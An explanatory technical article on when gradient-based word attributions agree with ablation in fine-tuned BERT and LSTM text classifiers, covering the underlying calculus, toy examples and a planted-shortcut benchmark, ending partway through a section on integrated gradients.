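# Gradient attributions in fine-tuned BERT-style models: when they match ablation, and why

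## What gradient attributions and ablation tests measure

A gradient attribution gives each word in a text a score, computed from the derivative of a neural network's output with respect to the numbers that represent that word. Researchers use these scores to estimate which words a text classifier relied on, for example when it labelled a film review positive. In ablation, they instead remove a word, run the classifier again and measure how much the output changes. Several studies have found that gradients identify the important words in classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, although they had done badly on earlier recurrent networks. Other studies dispute this finding, and what would explain it remains an open question.

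Gradient attribution came to text from computer vision, where it highlighted the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 partly to set his own work apart from such methods, which were then facing growing scepticism. Gradient attribution has since come back into use among the researchers who adopted his term, so knowing when to trust it still matters in practice.

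### BERT-style models and LSTM classifiers

BERT is a transformer. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table gives each token a vector of numbers, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Every layer contains an attention step, in which each token's vector takes in information from all the others.

BERT-style models go through two stages of training. In masked-language-model pretraining, the training program hides a small share of the tokens in unlabelled text, mostly behind a special mask token, and adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the hidden tokens well from the words on either side. Ordinary fine-tuning then adds a small classification layer and continues training on labelled examples of one task, with complete inputs. RoBERTa, a later model of the same design with a revised pretraining recipe,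 goes through the same two stages. The mask token therefore appears in pretraining inputs, but ordinary fine-tuning never pairs a partly masked sentence with a label.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes tokens in order and carries a running state from each one to the next. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) adds a second pass from the end of the text. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes the classifier that featured in most of the early arguments about explanation, a BiLSTM with a single attention mechanism on top that forms a weighted average of the states. An LSTM classifier usually starts with random parameters, except perhaps for its word vectors, and learns the rest from the labelled examples, whereas a BERT classifier starts from a network already trained on a large amount of text.

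### Four scores for one sentence

Suppose a fine-tuned BERT model labels the review "The plot is dull but the acting is great" positive. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the token embeddings and $f_c(x)$ the model's output for class $c$. In this example, $c$ is "positive" and $n$ is nine, excluding the markers BERT adds at either end. The expectations below assume a classifier that handles the sentence sensibly; they are not measurements.

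The gradient norm is the length of each token's gradient vector:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \rVert_2$$

One forward pass produces the output, and one backward pass produces all nine gradients. (Some papers use the L1 length, the sum of absolute values, instead of the L2 length shown here.) A high score means that some small shift in the token's vector would change the output a lot. "Great" and "dull" should both score high, and "but" might too, since it marks the contrast between them. But a length has no sign, so the L2 norm cannot separate positive influence from negative, as Madsen (2024) points out in *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*. The scores therefore don't show that "great" supports the label while "dull" counts against it.

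Gradient times input restores the sign by taking a dot product with the embedding itself:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

Gradient times input is the rate at which the output changes as the token's vector is scaled up or down from its current size. "Great" should come out positive and "dull" negative. Bastings and Filippova say that the gradient norm measures *sensitivity*, while gradient times input measures *saliency*, the contribution of the word that is actually there. A model can be very sensitive at a position even if the word there contributed little.

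Both scores have trouble with saturation. When a classifier is already close to certain, its output curve can be nearly flat, and then even the decisive word has a gradient close to zero. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline input $b$ to the real one:

$$\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)\right]\cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

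For the review, the baseline $b$ could be nine mask tokens or nine vectors of zeros. The calculation moves all nine positions together from the baseline to the sentence in $m$ small steps, through intermediate vectors that don't correspond to any words. As $m$ grows, the sum of the nine scores approaches $f_c(x)-f_c(b)$. Each score is one word's share of that difference, so the scores depend on the choice of baseline.

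Leave-one-out uses no derivatives:

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ ablated. The nine leave-one-out scores take ten forward passes, one for the full sentence and one for each ablated version. The scores also depend on the replacement operator, which determines what takes the missing token's place. Bastings and Filippova give the version that sets the embedding to zero, and mention a variant that deletes the word and closes the gap. Deleting "great" leaves the review ending at "the acting is". If the mask token replaces "great" instead, a model trained to fill in masks might infer from "dull but" that the missing word was favourable, and the positive score would then fall less.

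The gradient scores need not match the leave-one-out scores, because a gradient describes the function only very close to the input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) stresses this limitation for transformers in particular.

### Why faithfulness needs a proxy

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) use roughly this definition in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, and concede that it is loose. Researchers tend to define faithfulness by whichever test they run, and the tests give inconsistent results.

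Plausibility is a separate property, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg, argues that researchers do harm when they conflate the two. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. Everybody would be convinced by a list of the words that people say they would have used themselves, even though the list has nothing to do with the model. Suppose an attribution for the review above ranks "the" over "great". The scores alone don't show whether the attribution is wrong or the classifier really did pick up some quirk in how its training reviews used articles.

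Researchers cannot check an attribution against the right answer, because if they knew the right answer, they would not need the attribution. They therefore test faithfulness with proxies, three of which matter here.

In the most common test, the erasure test, the experimenter ranks the tokens by attribution score, ablates the top-ranked ones, and checks whether the model's performance falls faster than when random tokens are ablated. Madsen plots performance against the percentage of tokens masked, with one curve for tokens chosen by attribution and one for tokens chosen at random, and uses the area between the curves as a faithfulness score. A score of zero or less means the attribution did no better than chance. Two related measures work on single predictions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency concerns how much of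 the prediction remains when only those tokens are kept.

A well-known problem with erasure tests is that a review with half its words masked is out of distribution, unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, and the classifier's output may collapse for that reason alone. One remedy, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data as well and retrain. Hooker and colleagues, who devised it for images in 2019, found that retrained classifiers kept decent accuracy with 90% of the input gone, which suggests that much of the accuracy lost in tests without retraining came from the unfamiliar inputs. But Lyu and colleagues object that the retrained network is no longer the one whose attributions were in question. Redundancy also complicates the tests, because if a review contains both "great" and "superb", masking one may not change the output even though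 the model used it. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), by Madsen and three co-authors, therefore introduces a recursive version of ROAR that recomputes the attributions after each round of masking and retraining.

Erasure tests are also circular in a way that retraining does not fix. Lyu and colleagues observe that these tests use ablation as the ground truth for judging every other method; under some constraints, one popular erasure score reduces to leave-one-out. If gradients pass such a test, this largely shows that they agree with ablation, which is useful to know but is a narrower claim than faithfulness.

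Planting a known cue in the data avoids this circularity. The experimenter shuffles the labels of a real dataset to break their link with the text, then inserts an artificial cue that determines the new label. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, every article becomes "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A classifier that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, and a faithful attribution must point to them. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a method that finds one planted token could still fail on a real review, where the evidence is spread over a dozen words that modify one another.

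Agreement between methods is the weakest of the substitutes. Early critics of using attention weights as explanations argued, among other things, that the weights correlate poorly with gradient scores. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic to judge attention against gradients instead of simply using the gradients as explanations. Two methods can agree because they share a flaw, and disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong.

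None of this is standard yet. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still describes most treatments of faithfulness as informal or tied to specific tests, and proposes two conditions instead. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained to handle inputs altered in that way. Masking words in an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT is a doubtful test under the second condition, although BERT's pretraining on masked text makes the case less clear-cut than it would be for an LSTM. The same paper says that gradient methods violate the first condition, because local sensitivity does not match the size of the changes people care about. That seems too sweeping, since one can measure how well gradients predict the effect of removing a word in a given model, and the measurements conflict. A doctoral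 thesis from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *interpreting the methods that interpret language models* (2026), is more cautious. It says that the true explanation may stay hidden and that the choice of metric affects how far one can rely on the approximations.

### What "became faithful after fine-tuning" could mean

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that the faithfulness of gradient attributions depends on the task and the model. They treat that dependence as a reason to look for new kinds of explanation, and do not ask what about BERT-style models would make gradients more faithful after fine-tuning. Answering that question first requires specifying the comparison, because "became faithful after fine-tuning" can refer to four different ones.

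- LSTM against transformer. Only the architecture should differ, so a clean version would train both networks from random weights on the same labelled data.
- Trained from scratch against pretrained. The same transformer learns the same task twice, once from random weights and once from weights that masked-language-model pretraining produced.
- Before against after ordinary fine-tuning. This is the most literal reading and an awkward one to test. A pretrained model has no trained classification layer yet, so the experimenter must pick some other output to differentiate, such as the prediction for a masked word, or else train a classification layer while holding the rest of the network fixed.
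- Ordinary against masked fine-tuning. Both versions start from the same pretrained model, but in the masked version a random share of the tokens is hidden in part of each training batch.

Published studies often change several of these things at once. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), by Atanasova and colleagues, compares an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), which reprints the study, reports that the first two trained for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data), while the transformer began from a pretrained model and needed at most five. Any difference between the LSTM and the transformer could come from the architecture or the pretraining. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* has the same problem, because it attributes some differences between its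 BiLSTM and its RoBERTa to "model architecture", though only the RoBERTa was a pretrained language model. Madsen's thesis has a better-controlled comparison, between ordinary and masked fine-tuning with the same base model, datasets and attribution methods. But because masked fine-tuning trains the model on masked inputs, it may improve the test without improving the gradients.

The direction of the change is also in dispute. The diagnostic study found gradient methods at or near the top for all three architectures, including the LSTM. Its transformer scored higher than the other two on one measure, but that measure was plausibility, meaning agreement with the words human annotators had marked. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) summarises earlier work as showing that explanations of transformers are *less* faithful than those of simpler models.

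All four comparisons are also between different models, which makes the erasure test in particular less reliable. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) concludes that measures based on repeated masking are generally unsuitable for comparing interpretability across models. Masking any tokens produces a shallow drop in a model that tolerates missing words and a steep drop in a brittle one. Measuring each model against its own random-token curve removes only some of this difference, because the gap between the two curves still depends on how sharply that model reacts to losing words.

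## When a gradient predicts the effect of removing a word

All four comparisons assume that gradients and ablations can agree, even though a gradient measures the effect of very small changes to a word's vector and an ablation makes a large one. Calculus relates the two exactly, and the term by which they differ shows what properties a model needs for them to match.

### From the gradient to the ablation

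Suppose the replacement operator puts the vector $b_i$ in place of the embedding $x_i$. Slide the token's vector along the straight line from $x_i$ to $b_i$, keep every other token fixed, and add up the slope on the way. Write $d_i = x_i - b_i$ for the displacement, and $x^{(t)}$ for the input in which token $i$ has covered a fraction $t$ of the distance. Then

$$f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus i})=\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(x^{(t)}\big)\cdot d_i\,dt$$

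So leave-one-out is itself an average of gradients. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, state this identity for replacement by zero. A gradient attribution uses only the slope at the start of the path, where $t=0$. Separating out that slope gives

$$f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus i})=\underbrace{\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\cdot d_i}_{\text{first-order estimate}}+\underbrace{R_i}_{\text{remainder}},\qquad R_i=-\int_0^1 (1-t)\,d_i^{\top}H_{ii}\big(x^{(t)}\big)\,d_i\,dt$$

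Here $H_{ii}$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to token $i$'s own coordinates, which measures how sharply the output curves as that token moves. If the curvature is constant, the remainder is $-\tfrac12 d_i^{\top}H_{ii}d_i$. If the output follows a straight line along the path, the remainder is zero and the gradient predicts the ablation exactly. (*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods (2021)* has a plus sign on the second-order term, because it expands around the ablated input instead of the original one.)

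Gradient times input is the first-order estimate only for the replacement $b_i=0$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out this implicit zero reference in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, and *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) derives the same score as integrated gradients with a single step and an all-zero baseline. For ablation with BERT's mask token, the matching estimate is the dot product of the gradient with $x_i - m$, where $m$ is the mask token's embedding. Gradient times input estimates the effect of a different replacement, so it can disagree with mask ablation even in a linear model. The formula doesn't cover deletion, which shortens the sentence and shifts the position of every later word.

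Saturation makes the remainder large when the output is flat near $x_i$ and steep further along the path. Attention is a likely source of saturation because its weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into shares that sum to one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues show in *AtP* (2024) that when only one attended-to token's key vector changes, the softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve, and a linear approximation is particularly bad if either end of the path lies on a flat stretch. Their plots contain many false negatives, which are parts of the network that have a real effect but a far smaller gradient estimate. Ali and colleagues also blame attention heads and layer normalisation for unreliable gradient-times-input scores in transformers.

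The gradient's estimate also tends to be less accurate when the replacement embedding is far from the original. With constant curvature, the first-order estimate grows in proportion to the distance and the remainder grows with its square, so doubling the distance doubles the error relative to the estimate. An experimenter can make a perturbation to an image arbitrarily small, but the mask token's embedding is set by pretraining. A distant replacement may also be out of distribution, in which case the leave-one-out score itself may be unreliable.

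Only some interactions between words add to a single-word remainder. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves that when only one feature changes, every term that multiplies its change by another feature's change is zero, because the other features haven't moved. A plain product of two words' values therefore adds nothing to the remainder. Other interactions do add to it, when one word determines where the output starts to bend as another word moves. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Lowering $x_2$ doesn't change the output until $x_2$ passes 1, after which the output falls with it to 0. The gradient for $x_2$ is 0, but its leave-one-out effect is 1.

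Erasure tests ablate many words at once, and then the product terms come back. For a set $S$ of ablated tokens, the second-order approximation is

$$f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus S})\approx\sum_{i\in S}\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\cdot d_i-\tfrac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}d_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,d_j$$

where $H_{ij}$ holds the second derivatives that couple token $i$ to token $j$. Gradients can thus match leave-one-out on every single word and still mispredict an erasure curve. The same problem arises inside networks. Zhang, Zheng and Wang caution in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) that accurate estimates for components taken one at a time don't imply faithfulness when an experimenter intervenes on many components together.

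### Three two-word classifiers

For example, suppose a sentence has two words whose embeddings are single numbers $u$ and $v$, both equal to 1, and ablating a word sets its embedding to 0. The table gives the scores for three possible classifiers, with zero as the baseline for integrated gradients.

| Classifier output | Word | Gradient times input | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
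| $\tanh(3u+0.5v)$ | $u$ | 0.011 | 0.536 | 0.856 |
| | $v$ | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.143 |
| $u(2-u)+0.3v$ | $u$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | $v$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $u+v-uv$ | $u$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The tanh classifier outputs 0.998, just under its upper limit of 1, where the slope of tanh is only 0.0036. Removing $u$ reduces the output to $\tanh(0.5)=0.462$. Gradient times input underestimates that drop by a factor of about 49 and the effect of $v$ by a factor of 1.7. It still ranks the words correctly, because a single squashing function at the end multiplies both gradients by the same small slope, which preserves the ratio of the weights, 3 to 0.5.

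Similarly, when a two-class text classifier is very confident about a review, converting its raw score to a probability shrinks every word's gradient by the same factor. The words in that review keep the same ranking, but their scores can't be compared with scores from other reviews, because the same word gets a smaller score when the classifier is more confident.

In $u(2-u)+0.3v$, only the term for $u$ flattens. It peaks at $u=1$, so the gradient for $u$ is zero there, although removing the word lowers the output by 1. This time the gradients are not scaled by a common factor that would preserve their order, and the gradient ranks $v$ above $u$ while ablation ranks $u$ above $v$. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, to argue against plain gradients. Integrated gradients give the correct value of 1 for $u$ by averaging the slope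 $2-2t$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Adding the second-order term also gives 1, since the curvature is $-2$ and the term is minus one half of that.

Integrated gradients can be a poor estimate of leave-one-out. In the tanh classifier, they give $v$ a score of 0.143, about 46 times its leave-one-out effect. Integrated gradients average over a path on which all the words move together, whereas recovering leave-one-out requires a path on which only the ablated word moves. Ancona and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a small tanh network that classified handwritten digits, where gradient times input tracked single-feature ablation better than the other gradient-based methods did, including integrated gradients.

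The classifier $u+v-uv$ behaves like a logical "or", with an output of 1 if either word is present, as with "great" and "superb" earlier. When both are present, gradient times input and leave-one-out each give zero to both words, yet removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same point with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1. The two measures agree here because both miss the words' joint effect, so neither is faithful in Lyu and colleagues' sense.

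*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explains that zero differently. It expands the output around the input with every feature at its baseline. In this expansion, a word's leave-one-out effect is the word's own effect plus every interaction that involves it. For the "or" classifier, $u$ contributes 1 on its own and $-1$ through its overlap with $v$. In an expansion around the full sentence, the same cancellation occurs inside the gradient with respect to $u$, which is $1-v=0$. If $u is removed, the gradient with respect to $v$ and the leave-one-out effect of $v$ both rise from 0 to 1. Recursive ROAR recomputes attributions to catch changes like this.

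The "or" classifier's output is also linear in each word when the others are held fixed, even though the words interact strongly. This is enough for gradients to agree with leave-one-out. If the two agree in BERT, that would not show that BERT adds up independent word scores, which is unlikely anyway because BERT can handle phrases like "not good".

Ancona and colleagues prove that several attribution methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and single-feature ablation, correctly predict the effect of removing any group of features if and only if the model behaves linearly. In that case, all the methods give identical scores. A very shallow feed-forward network trained on IMDB film reviews came close to this in their experiments, with each word contributing almost independently of its context.

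### What the gradient norm bounds

Many of the reported successes in BERT concern the gradient norm, which has a looser connection to ablation. Its relation to the first-order estimate is

$$\big|\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\cdot d_i\big|=\lVert\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2\,|\cos\theta_i|\;\le\;\lVert\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the displacement. So the norm, multiplied by the distance moved, gives the largest first-order change that any move of that length could cause. It does not estimate the effect of any particular replacement. The L1 norm has a matching bound in which the distance is the largest change to any single coordinate; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives such pairings from Hölder's inequality, the general form of the bound above.

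These bounds come from the study of adversarial examples, where they make sense. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) stress that an attack reaches the bound only because the attacker can align the perturbation with the gradient. Under random noise, the contributions of different coordinates mostly cancel. The mask token's embedding, by contrast with an attacker's perturbation, doesn't depend on the gradient. In the 768 dimensions of the standard BERT model, a random direction typically has a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, with the gradient, so the first-order change would be about 4% of the bound. Real differences between word embeddings aren't random, so this figure is only a rough guide to how loose the bound can be.

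The bound also leaves out the remainder. For $u$ in the classifier $u(2-u)+0.3v$, the bound is zero but the effect of ablation is 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for finite perturbations. The first-order term dominated in their experiments, but those used image changes meant to be barely visible, and removing a word is a much larger change.

The gradient norm can give the wrong ranking even when the model is exactly linear. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for future capital, $1.05x_1+10x_2$, where someone has invested \$100,000 in $x_1$ and \$1,000 in $x_2$. The gradient is larger for $x_2$, which correctly shows where to put the next dollar, but $x_1$ accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. The ranking is wrong because the norm ignores how far removal moves each input. The norm also ignores the direction of that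 move. If a token's gradient is $(10,1)$ and its displacement is $(0,1)$, the gradient's norm is about 10, but the effect of removing the token is 1.

Conversely, the norm can rank words correctly in a model that is far from linear. The tanh classifier's gradient norms correctly put $u$ above $v$, even though 98% of the effect of removing $u$ is remainder. So when the gradient norm passes an erasure test on a fine-tuned BERT, the result shows that the model tends to be most sensitive at the positions where removing the word has the largest effect. Either near-linearity, with displacements of similar length and angle, or a shared squashing function would produce that pattern, so the result does not show that BERT is nearly linear in its inputs.

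### Measuring whether a model meets the conditions

The first-order estimate will match leave-one-out if curvature is low along each single-word path. It can predict the effect of removing a group of words only if interactions within the group are also weak. The gradient norm ranks words by their first-order effects only if the words are also at similar distances from their replacements, and the directions to those replacements make similar angles with the gradient. An experimenter can check all these conditions on a trained model.

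Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, propose *normalised curvature*, which is the size of the second-derivative matrix divided by the size of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{C}_f(x)=\frac{\lVert\nabla^2 f(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Without the division by the gradient, multiplying a model's output by ten would multiply its curvature by ten, even though the model would be no less linear. This would be a serious flaw when comparing an LSTM with a BERT classifier whose outputs have a different scale. In their analysis, the error of the linear approximation, relative to the gradient's size, is at most half the largest normalised curvature times the squared distance. Their recipe for training low-curvature networks doesn't cover self-attention, so it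 can't be applied to BERT unchanged, though the definition of normalised curvature can.

Normalised curvature takes the worst direction, while an ablation moves a word in one known direction. A measure from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, suits that case better. They study attribution patching, which applies the first-order estimate to components inside a language model instead of to its input words. Their reliability score, in the notation used here, is

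$$\frac{\big|d_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,d_i\big|}{2\,\big|\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\cdot d_i\big|}$$

A value near 1 means that curvature could change the size or even the sign of the estimate. Computing it takes one additional backward pass and doesn't require building the full matrix $H_{ii}$. It is a useful but noisy warning of large errors. On Pythia-410M, a small open language model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

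Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). So we can't tell whether BERT or an LSTM curves more along a word's path just from the nonlinear functions each contains.

The interaction between two words is the effect of removing both minus the two leave-one-out effects. For the "or" classifier this is $1-0-0=1$, so the whole effect is interaction. Testing every pair in a long review takes a lot of compute, and testing every larger group is infeasible, so larger groups have to be sampled. Ancona and colleagues drew a hundred random groups of each size from each input, summed the attributions in each group, and correlated those sums with the change in output when the group was removed. If the correlation for leave-one-out scores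 falls as the groups grow, interactions are a likely reason.

Distances are the easiest to check, since this only requires computing $\lVert x_i-b_i\rVert$ and $\cos\theta_i$ for every token. Ranking the tokens by gradient norm, then by norm times distance, then by the absolute first-order estimate, and finally by the absolute leave-one-out effect can show where the gradient norm diverges from ablation. A large change in order at the second ranking points to unequal distances, one at the third to unequal angles, and one at the last to curvature.

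For an overall summary, one can compare the remainders with the total change:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i\big|f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus i})-\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\cdot d_i\big|}{\sum_i\big|f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus i})\big|}$$

The ratio $\rho$ sums over words before dividing because the ratio for a single word becomes very large when its ablation effect is close to zero. A ratio of 0 means the first-order estimates are exact. The ratio is 0.98 for $\tanh(3u+0.5v)$ and 0.77 for $u(2-u)+0.3v$, yet only for the tanh classifier does the gradient rank the words in the same order as ablation. For $u+v-uv$, the ratio is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. It therefore makes sense to report $\rho$ with a rank correlation and some joint ablations.

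*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared gradient estimates with real interventions on the connections inside a language model and found a fairly weak relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. Along the path traced for one outlying connection, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. Saturation in the tanh classifier causes the opposite error, because the slope at the start is too small.

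Zhang and Wang report errors of 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects for the five most important components, across fourteen combinations of model and task. Rank correlations varied by model, from 0.35 to 0.72. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by real intervention but 27th by gradient. Adding the second-order term reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen combinations. In the remaining one, the displacement was too large for a quadratic approximation, and the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the path into five steps reduced it to 18%.

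All of these measurements come from next-token prediction models, and the interventions replaced internal activations instead of input words, so we can't infer from them how large $\rho$ is for a fine-tuned BERT. But they show that the same first-order formula can be nearly exact on one task and badly wrong on another, which makes it risky to assume either outcome for BERT without measuring.

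## Tests with planted shortcut words in BERT and LSTM classifiers

The strongest evidence that gradients find the right words in a fine-tuned BERT comes from a test that checks them against planted words rather than ablation. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in training data, checked that BERT and LSTM classifiers had learned to rely on them, and counted how often each attribution method ranked those words at the top. The gradient norm did very well on BERT and much worse on the LSTM, while gradient times input did the reverse.

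### How the test works

The experimenter takes texts from a real dataset, inserts special tokens at random positions, and sets each label according to those tokens alone. Filippova and Ebert (2022), two of the paper's authors, call the tokens "zeroa" and "onea" in a blog post of the same title. The paper uses three kinds of planted shortcut:

- Single token. "Zeroa" means class 0 and "onea" means class 1.
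- Token in context. "Zeroa" and "onea" determine the label only if another special token also appears in the text.
- Ordered pair. Both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" therefore belongs to class 0, but without "onea" the review keeps its original positive label.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that occur in practice. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review. For these two rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted a single special token into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that the classifier couldn't treat every special token as a signal. The modified datasets were 20% larger than the originals, so about one training example in six followed the planted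 rule.

They applied each rule to three English datasets. SST2 contains film-review texts averaging 20 tokens, IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. For each of the nine combinations of rule and dataset, they fine-tuned a BERT model and trained a bidirectional LSTM that started from pretrained word vectors.

Two checks show that the classifiers learned the rules. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, accuracy averaged more than 99.9% for both architectures and never fell below 99.7%. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the new labels. Learning the shortcut lowered average accuracy on the unmodified test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

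The main measure is precision, the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}$$

$D$ is the set of test texts. On a two-token rule, a method that always finds one token and misses the other scores 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking one must read, on average, to find every shortcut token.

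### Each architecture favours a different score

The table gives the precision of the two simplest gradient scores. The gradient norm here is the L2 version; the L1 version gives the same results on BERT and similar ones on the LSTM.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Gradient norm, BERT | Gradient norm, LSTM | Gradient times input, BERT | Gradient times input, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Single token | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
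| | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | Single token | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| | Token in context | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity | Single token | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

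The gradient norm has many scores near 0.5 on the LSTM, but all of them come from two-token shortcuts. On single tokens in SST2 and IMDB, the norm works about as well on the LSTM as on BERT. On single tokens in Toxicity, its precision on the LSTM is only 0.37, but the planted token's mean rank is 2, so when the token wasn't first it was usually ranked close to first.

On the LSTM, the norm does not rank both tokens of a pair near the top. On SST2, one has to read down to the 11th place on average to find both tokens of a token-in-context shortcut, and to the 15th for an ordered pair. On BERT, the mean rank is 2 for both shortcut types, the best possible value.

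Gradient times input finds all single-token shortcuts on the LSTM but never scores above 0.59 on BERT. It also beats the gradient norm on the LSTM for every two-token shortcut except the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, where gradient times input scores 0.35 on both architectures.

The two scores start from the same gradient vectors. For single tokens in SST2, the length of BERT's gradient (the gradient norm) picks out the planted token 99% of the time, while the dot product of that gradient with the embedding (gradient times input) picks it out 29% of the time. Someone who computed only gradient norms would conclude that gradients are more faithful in BERT than in the LSTM, and someone who computed only gradient times input would conclude the opposite. The result is therefore about how to reduce a gradient vector to one number, and it does not show that BERT's gradients are better in general.

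A third reduction, averaging the gradient's components, also fails on BERT, with precision between 0.34 and 0.46 in all nine settings. Averaging is the same as taking a dot product with a vector whose entries are all equal. Like gradient times input, it keeps only the part of the gradient along one direction, and positive and negative components can cancel, which cannot happen with the norm.

When gradient times input fails to rank the planted token first in BERT, it seems that it usually gives the token a large score with the wrong sign. For single planted tokens in SST2, the mean rank is 17. The planted token came first in 29% of the texts, so its average rank in the other 71% must have been about $(17-0.29)/0.71\approx 23.5$. The texts average only 20 tokens (somewhat more once BERT splits rare words), so most of the misses were near the very bottom of the ranking. A token with a small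 score would rank in the middle, between the positive and negative scores. Ranking by absolute value might therefore recover many of the misses, but Bastings and colleagues do not report that variant.

Gradient times input can give a token the wrong sign even when the classifier uses the token correctly. It estimates the effect of shrinking the token's vector towards zero, but in BERT a shorter vector for "zeroa" need not act as a weaker "zeroa". It is unclear why the LSTM does better in this respect. Bastings and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about the norm, that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy.

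### Integrated gradients and LIME

On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline has exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine settings, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing. Since averaging gradients along the path doesn't help, saturation is probably not why gradient times input fails.

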